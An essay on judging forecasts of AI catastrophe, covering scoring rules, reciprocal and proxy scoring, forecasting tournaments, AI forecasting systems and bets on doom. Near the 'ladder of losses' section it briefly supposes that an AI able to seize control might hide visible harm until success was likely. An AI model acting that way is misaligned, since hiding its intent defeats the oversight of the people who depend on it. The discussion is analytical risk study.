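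Larger errors take fewer events to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of a series of independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of *n* events all failing to happen would be 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at 29 events. For forecasts of 1 percent, it takes 299 events, and for forecasts of 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, it takes 787.

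Even if none of the 29 events happened, that would establish little. It would count against 10 percent, but if the true chance of each were 5 percent, the same result would still occur about 23 percent of the time. If the true chance were only 1 percent, there would be a one in four chance that at least one of the events happened, so even then the result would not be assured. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, notes more generally that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with suitable scores.

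A stricter mathematical limit applies to forecasts of quantities, in which the forecaster gives a probability for every possible value, such as every possible death toll. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) for the result that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish such forecasts by how they treat the far extremes. A forecast with the wrong tail can have almost the same expected score as the correct one. This is a problem for anyone deriving the chance of extinction from a forecast of death tolls, as in the extrapolation from terrorist attacks. It doesn't affect yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, because both the Brier and log scores can distinguish 1 percent from 10 percent given enough cases.

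### One question, asked once

For AI extinction there is a single case, and the likelier result is the less informative one. Take someone who is evenly split between two hypotheses, one on which the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is 10 percent and one on which it is 0.1 percent. Survival favours the second only slightly, so if everyone is still here in 2031, the person's credence in the first should be

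0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47,

which leaves 53 percent for the second. Their overall forecast for another period of the same length and danger would fall from 5.05 to 4.79 percent. A sceptic who declared victory in 2031 would be claiming far more than that.

If the two hypotheses stayed fixed, it would take 29 such periods in a row to bring the probability of the first below 5 percent. At a little over four years each, that is about 125 years, during which AI would change so much that nobody would still be testing the same hypothesis. People might also have survived partly because the warnings led them to take precautions.

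If human extinction happens, nobody is left to collect a reward for forecasting it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this with a manager who asks an employee for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee can be rewarded only if the firm survives, and has the most to gain by saying zero.

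If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *p*, states *q*, and faces a Brier penalty only when humanity survives, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest at *q* = 0 whatever *p* is. The log score's infinite penalty for wrongly saying zero doesn't help, because nobody would be left to impose it. Rewards for accuracy on extinction questions therefore push forecasts down, the opposite of the inflation that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Proper scoring rules fail here because whether a question is scored depends on its answer. They still work if the organisers score only a random sample of the questions.

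A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to pay forecasters their rewards, but Lehmann doubts that the prospect of a reward after a global catastrophe would motivate experts much.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The organisers can score the forecasts without waiting until 2100 or needing anyone to survive the event.

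The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the result as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer, but forecasters can also settle on other answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

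Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the work, that the others know at least one person will, and that everyone who does the work expects the rest to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only stable answer. The last assumption is reasonable for pandemics, which have historical data. It is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration worked hard and still disagreed widely.

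The paper's formal model shows what happens when people expect to disagree. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

If she expects everyone's estimates to centre on the truth, both parts lead her to report honestly. But suppose she believes the risk is 10 percent and expects the others to say 1 percent. If matching them matters to her three times as much as the truth, she should say 3.25 percent. If the organisers double the prize, she should say about 2.3 percent. A bigger prize may persuade people to work harder, but it also gives them more reason to conform.

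Private knowledge creates a similar problem. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. But if the fact is a confidential result from inside an AI company and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 95 percent. Even if one person learns it, the team's median forecast may hardly change.

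### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, including COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. A random third expected a Brier score based on the outcomes, another third expected to be scored on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest knew that accuracy would not affect their pay.

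Promising people a reciprocal score made them more accurate than offering no incentive, and nearly as accurate as promising them a Brier score. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with neither. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, at −0.51 against −0.61 (*p* = 0.03).

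The experiment was an easy test, though. Lehmann points out that the participants had to predict superforecasters, whom they probably trusted more than themselves, rather than a rival group of equals. The prizes also went only to the five most accurate people in each condition. Sempere and Lawsen warn in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes for the top few places encourage people to distort their probabilities, because an extreme forecast can give the best chance of winning even if it scores worse on average. This criticism applies to both kinds of scoring in the experiment.

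In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 pandemic policies would affect US deaths from COVID. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Nobody can check the policy estimates, because the United States did not run each policy separately. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths, and despite their close agreement about the policies, these predictions were much too low. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the country reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

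Proxy scoring, a close relative, compares each forecast with the crowd's combined forecast, and the evidence for it is encouraging. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found that it was competitive with ordinary scoring when a geopolitical tournament had few questions. One likely reason is that outcomes are noisy. If an event has a 10 percent chance and doesn't happen, as is usual, ordinary scoring rates a forecast of zero best, whereas proxy scoring favors forecasts near the crowd's figure, say 9 percent. Lehmann also reports an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which people forecast more accurately under proxy scoring than when simply asked, and about as accurately as under the Brier score. For AI forecasters, *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* reports a strong correlation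 between proxy scores and scores based on outcomes.

This is good evidence that a crowd's forecast can replace the actual outcome in scoring, on questions where crowds already do well. Researchers can't run the same check on AI extinction, and the scores would depend on which crowd they chose. Whatever they believed themselves, forecasters should have said about 0.12 percent if they were rewarded for predicting the sceptics' answer in the 2023 collaboration, and about 20 percent if they were rewarded for predicting the worried participants' answer.

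The organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that people with good judgement see less danger, or that people whose own forecasts are near the middle of the group find it easier to guess where the middle is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about AI systems that might have experiences, found that skill at predicting peers was largely unrelated to most of the experts' own beliefs. It cautions that this skill may reveal little about whether those beliefs are accurate.

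Narayanan and Kapoor add that publishing the tournament's medians has made the method harder to use again. Anyone who enters a similar tournament can look up 0.38 and 3 percent and adjust them slightly, since the other entrants will probably do the same. The forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned more about AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which argues for reciprocal scoring in this field, presents it as a supplement to scoring against outcomes, a more modest role that is easier to defend.

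### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed another way to reward answers that nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method rewards good predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of the shares people predicted for it.

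Suppose experts have to say whether the chance of AI catastrophe this century is above 5 percent. If they predict on average that 20 percent will say yes and 30 percent do, each expert who says yes scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and each who says no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to how common it is. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is above 5 percent should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, so they have a reason to give it even if they expect to be in the minority. In this respect the method improves on rewarding agreement.

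The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that everyone started with the same prior beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen. Lehmann notes that data from other studies often contradict this assumption, and disagreements about AI catastrophe seem to be an extreme example. The original version also needs many respondents and works only for questions with fixed categories, so organisers would have to sort probabilities into bands. Participants can sometimes earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers. In one experiment, players paid by a related method, peer prediction, quickly learned to do this, while those who received a flat fee reported more truthfully.

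Most experiments on the truth serum have tested only the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. This does seem to make people more honest. In one study, participants who could give away real earnings donated 44 percent. Others said they would donate 77 percent when the question was hypothetical, but only 47 percent after hearing that the scoring rewarded truth. A method like this might help test whether some AI forecasts are marketing, but it can't show whether a sincere forecast is right. After reviewing more than 25 such mechanisms, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

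### Questions that will have answers

The last option is to score forecasters on AI questions that resolve sooner and give more weight to those who do well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can directly measure a forecaster's calibration on AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones, but they warn that a question precise enough to score may no longer be about anything important. When they wrote in 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which the question defined as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

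Questions that resolve sooner can supply more cases to score, but fewer independent ones than a simple count suggests. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of 29 AI milestones, and all of them depend on a single breakthrough that itself has a 10 percent chance. The chance that none of them happens is then 90 percent, compared with 5 percent if they were independent, so if none happens, that is almost no evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

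No one yet knows how far skill at questions like these carries over to longer-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare how accurate its tournament participants are on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, so the longest-range results are more than two decades away.

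## Whether accuracy on nearer questions tells us whom to trust on catastrophe

Most superforecasters give AI catastrophe a low probability, and many people take this as a reason to think the risk is low. They reason that someone who has often been right on resolved questions is probably good at forecasting, and so deserves more weight on unresolved ones. This inference is sound when the old questions resemble the new one. But forecasts of elections and oil prices differ from forecasts of AI catastrophe in subject, time range and the size of the probabilities, and any of these differences might prevent skill from carrying over.

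### Records over years and decades

Forecasting skill lasts beyond the next few weeks. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is a small part of the time until 2050 or 2100.

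In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues tested a much longer range by scoring forecasts of up to 25 years that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts decades ahead, at least in some fields. But the researchers had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI has been changing quickly. A 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten calls this study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasting. Few such studies exist because researchers don't want to wait 50 years for a result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, adds that it is hard to find short-range questions that can stand in for the long-run outcomes.

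### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The persuasion tournament of 2022 offers a more direct test, because the same people answered both near and distant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. (The larger number apparently counts different dates and parts of the tournament's 59 questions separately.) Four of the results were about AI. They covered three benchmarks, which test competition mathematics (MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned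 to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The ratio of the two probabilities in each row shows how strongly that result favours the experts. For the olympiad it is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the same unexpectedly fast improvement explains all four, the combined evidence is only about as strong as a single row, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

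The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting a lot from new technology.

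The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than the individuals but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

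The success of the no-change rule makes it harder to use these scores to judge forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes that success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, a forecaster who understands the world well gets almost the same score as one who never expects anything dramatic. Both will also give AI catastrophe a low probability, though only the first has a reason for it.

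The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had given clearly lower or higher figures for AI, that would have been some reason to side with them. Participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers did tend to give lower estimates, but if that skill were a sign of good judgement in general, those who were more accurate about the world should have tended to give lower estimates too.

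The result is weaker evidence against a link than it may seem, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation between scores and risk estimates. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. A real link could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the tournament doesn't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

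More of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. That would be a better test than the one so far.

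### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting harm

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, but correcting their view of progress can raise their estimate of the danger only up to a limit. LEAP's median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures, thinks these are the only two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If a run of surprises persuades them to raise that chance to 80 percent, their estimate becomes 8.4 percent. It can't go above 10 percent however fast AI improves, because the 10 percent is their answer to a separate question about what very capable AI would do.

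The main disagreement is over that separate question. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed about how capable AI would become, but not about catastrophe, so a good record of forecasting benchmark and olympiad results can't show which side is right. Someone in 1920 could have correctly predicted how fast aeroplanes would fly by 1960 and still have been badly wrong about how often they would crash.

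The same goes for the best-known detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. When the group graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and it later put the figure nearer 75 percent. A development the scenario placed two years away would take roughly three years at the first pace and two years and eight months at the second. This is quite a good result for such an ambitious forecast, even allowing for the forecasters having graded their own work. It is a reason to take their views on the speed of AI development seriously, but it is very little evidence about the ending, because none of the graded measures was about whether AI would turn on people.

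LEAP has had less time to build a record, and an early case shows that its forecasts can be hard to grade. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the suspension didn't count because the models were already on the market. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene soon was right about what matters for safety but may still lose points on this question.

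Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this as another miss. Some of the experts it cites think the misses may amount to one piece of bad luck, because AI capabilities tend to rise together and progress was faster than expected for a few years. Others suspect the forecasters' method. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works better than theorising on most subjects, but in AI the people who reasoned from the idea that more computing power reliably produces better models have often done better.

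If the second explanation is right, it somewhat weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimates, because those also start from how rarely disasters of this size have happened. But it doesn't show that theorising also works for catastrophe, because the idea about computing power rested on years of measurements, and no comparable measurements connect an AI system's abilities to how many people it will kill.

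### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026 some of the best short-range forecasters have been AI systems. Most consist of an ordinary language model and a program that takes it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave a 7 percent chance and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The agreement is impressive, but nobody can check the answer until 2040. FutureSearch's forecast also explicitly assumed no "transformative AI acceleration", so if AI does transform medicine by then, forecasts that made the same assumption will probably all be wrong.

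How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters depends on the test. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of studies by Metaculus, reported that the website's team of professional forecasters had beaten a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests. It also cast doubt on most earlier claims that AI had caught up, because they were based on questions that had already resolved, and a model may have seen the answers. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems performed statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters on the institute's own test, which uses questions that are still open. The institute cautioned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate how they would do now.

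Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected that the people in that comparison had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. Its *Not So Fast* also pointed out that some questions included a prediction-market price, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August had beaten the market price, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those forecasters include the superforecasters' median, so the criticism applies to people as well. The criticism matters here because a system that does well by copying a good market has nothing comparable to copy when the question is about human extinction.

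Judging by later contests, the best people and the best machines now seem about equally good at forecasting questions that resolve within months. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

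AI systems have not shown the same skill on the kinds of question that matter most for catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional forecasts around 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. They also said that asking a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't work well, because the system raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what would follow.

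Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that catastrophe is more likely if the next models are unusually powerful. The powerful models might cause the catastrophe, or companies racing each other and neglecting safety might cause both. To test whether AI systems can distinguish causes from correlations, the institute is having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Nobody can do this with the real world, so the experiment can measure only how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones.

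*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future post by a blogger who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, attributes the machines' success mainly to their speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical records and detailed analysis instead of taking shortcuts. This should help a great deal with an Ethiopian election, but much less with an event that has no historical record.

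### A ladder of losses

The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless begun to use AI systems to forecast catastrophe. In its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which started in September 2026, each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The four leading models' median forecast of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100 on a similar question.

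AIRO's figures imply a risk of about 0.3 percent a year between 2031 and 2050 and about half that afterwards, with the danger peaking before the middle of the century. The four models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold difference, even though all four are close to the state of the art. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two, and all four were probably trained on much of the same text, including published human estimates of this risk, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

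AIRO also covers smaller losses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a range that starts at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, and thinks the smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks" because we can observe them. This is the most promising answer so far to the complaint that nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe. If AIRO's forecasts of thousand-death events prove accurate over the next ten years, should we believe its figure for 800 million deaths?

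An AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people also kills a thousand, so its chance equals the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand multiplied by the chance that such an event grows to kill 800 million. For 2050, LEAP's median expert gave 62 percent to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and 2 percent to the global catastrophe. If one person held both views, seeing the smaller event happen would raise their forecast of the catastrophe only from 2 percent to 2/62, or about 3.2 percent. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on the smaller event and still have no idea how likely it is to grow into a catastrophe.

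Looking at disasters of several sizes tells us more than looking at one size, because it shows how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. But measuring this takes many disasters. Imagine two forecasters who agree that AI will cause ten disasters that each kill at least a thousand people. One thinks disasters become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, and the other thinks they become ten times rarer. Going from a thousand deaths to 800 million takes nearly six tenfold increases, so the first forecaster's chance of at least one disaster that large is about 1.5 percent and the second's is about 1 in 80,000. Suppose all ten disasters happen and three of them kill more than 10,000 people each. At least 37,000 people have died, but the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 4.5 to 1.

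That calculation assumes that the same pattern holds at every scale of harm, which is doubtful for AI. LEAP's forecasters expected the smallest disasters to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Worried researchers expect the largest to come from AI systems that take control, and a system capable of that might avoid visible harm until it was likely to succeed. If so, ten years without visible harm would be weak evidence that a takeover was unlikely. Smaller disasters could also make the largest one less likely, and some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected early disasters to lead to protective laws. AIRO's definitions are a further complication because they count money as well as deaths, with $220 billion of damage equivalent to 100,000 deaths. A model might therefore forecast that rung well because it predicts the cost of cybercrime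 well.

Nearer questions are most useful when the route to disaster is specific. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether models pass that test, but it is much harder to learn whether passing it makes an epidemic five times more likely. If the true risk stayed at 0.3 percent a year, it would take almost 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour that figure over 1.5 percent by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, provided that investigators could tell that people had caused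 it.

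## Bets on the end of the world

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe will go unchecked for years, but a forecaster can bet money on one today. Some economists think a forecaster's willingness to bet shows whether to take the forecast seriously. Tabarrok (2012) gave this view its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*.

### The case for betting

Pundits usually lose nothing when they turn out to be wrong, but a bet makes them pay. Tabarrok argues in *Bets and Beliefs* that the prospect of paying makes people think more carefully, so they talk less nonsense. Betting also forces people to define their terms. Two people can argue about doom for years without noticing that they mean different events, but a betting contract has to specify the event, so neither can later claim to have meant something else.

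The economist Tyler Cowen feared that expecting scholars to bet would become a tax on ideas. His colleague Bryan Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the expectation is a tax on false ideas. He conceded that it also taxes thinking out loud, but only for people who refuse to back down after constructive criticism. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* relayed a more technical objection from the blogger Noah Smith, that a bet may be insurance. An AI company employee could bet on a crash in the industry because they would need the money if it happened, without thinking a crash likely. Tabarrok accepts this possibility but thinks it unusual, because most bets are on things that people can't easily insure against or offset elsewhere.

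Caplan has a long record of winning public bets. When someone asked him in 2013 why advocates of betting don't bet more, he answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013).

### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on human extinction has the same flaw as a reward for forecasting it, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A pessimist who stakes $100 loses it if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't, so even someone 99 percent sure of extinction should refuse the bet at any odds.

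Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, and pays back more if the world survives. In January 2017 Caplan announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with goals its makers did not intend ends the world before 1 January 2030.

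A bet of this kind needs a lot of defining. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world in a specific way, but not if somebody builds an AI, releases it and causes the same result by accident. The two also agreed on what to do if the official inflation index became unreliable, and on which heirs would inherit the debt.

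### What the 2017 bet reveals

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a real interest rate (the rate above inflation) of about 5.5 percent a year. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

To get a probability out of it, suppose that Yudkowsky, if he were sure the world would survive, would pay real interest of at most *r* a year to have money now. He breaks even when the repayment he expects to make equals what the $100 is worth to him by 2030:

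200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13,

where *p* is his credence in doom. If *r* is 2 percent, the right-hand side is about 129 and *p* is 35 percent. If *r* is 4 percent, *p* falls to 17 percent. Someone who would have paid 5.5 percent anyway reveals nothing by accepting, since the terms suit them even if they think doom is impossible. An observer who doesn't know *r* therefore can't tell whether the borrower's credence is above a third or close to zero.

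The 35 percent also assumes that the borrower has no cheaper source of money. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so a $100 bank loan at 2 percent real interest would be better than Caplan's whatever the borrower believes.

There is another reason not to read much into the odds of this bet. Yudkowsky said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He had joked to himself about exploiting Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Another reader pointed out that the sum was trivial over such a long period.

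A smaller bet mentioned in the same comments is better designed. A reader wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of both happening is 1 percent or less. If he thought such an AI had an even chance of being built, he would have to think the chance of surviving it was at most 2 percent. The odds therefore relate directly to what a superintelligence would do, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about most.

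### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has bet larger sums over shorter periods. In the first bet, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

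| Bet | Paid now | Owed if the world survives | Period | Real interest a year | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Just under 4 years | At least 19% | About 46% |

The last column again assumes a borrower who would otherwise pay 2 percent. Few people need money so badly that they would pay 20 percent above inflation for it, so Colbourn's bets are stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's bet is of his own. They also fit what Colbourn has said. Before the first bet he told Grilo that human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Afterwards he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50 percent.

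But Colbourn said that his main motive was to show how serious he was, and that PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than anyone could with twice as much in 2028. He also expected his own high-risk investments to more than double if the world survived. Some readers complained that people who bet at a loss for publicity make all bets less informative. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss, but the problem remains for anyone trying to work out a probability from his terms. A campaigner who put the chance of doom at 20 percent might accept the same deal and treat the expected loss as an advertising expense.

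### What a 10 percent forecast justifies

Colbourn gives doom a much higher probability than the 10 percent in the headlines. To see what a lower probability would justify, suppose several people would pay 2 percent real interest if they were sure of survival. None of them can get a cheaper loan, and they differ only in the probability they give to doom within four years.

| Chance of doom in four years | Highest real interest a year | Most they should promise for $100 now |
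|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | $108 |
| 10% | 4.7% | $120 |
| 50% | 21.3% | $216 |
| 90% | 81.4% | $1,082 |

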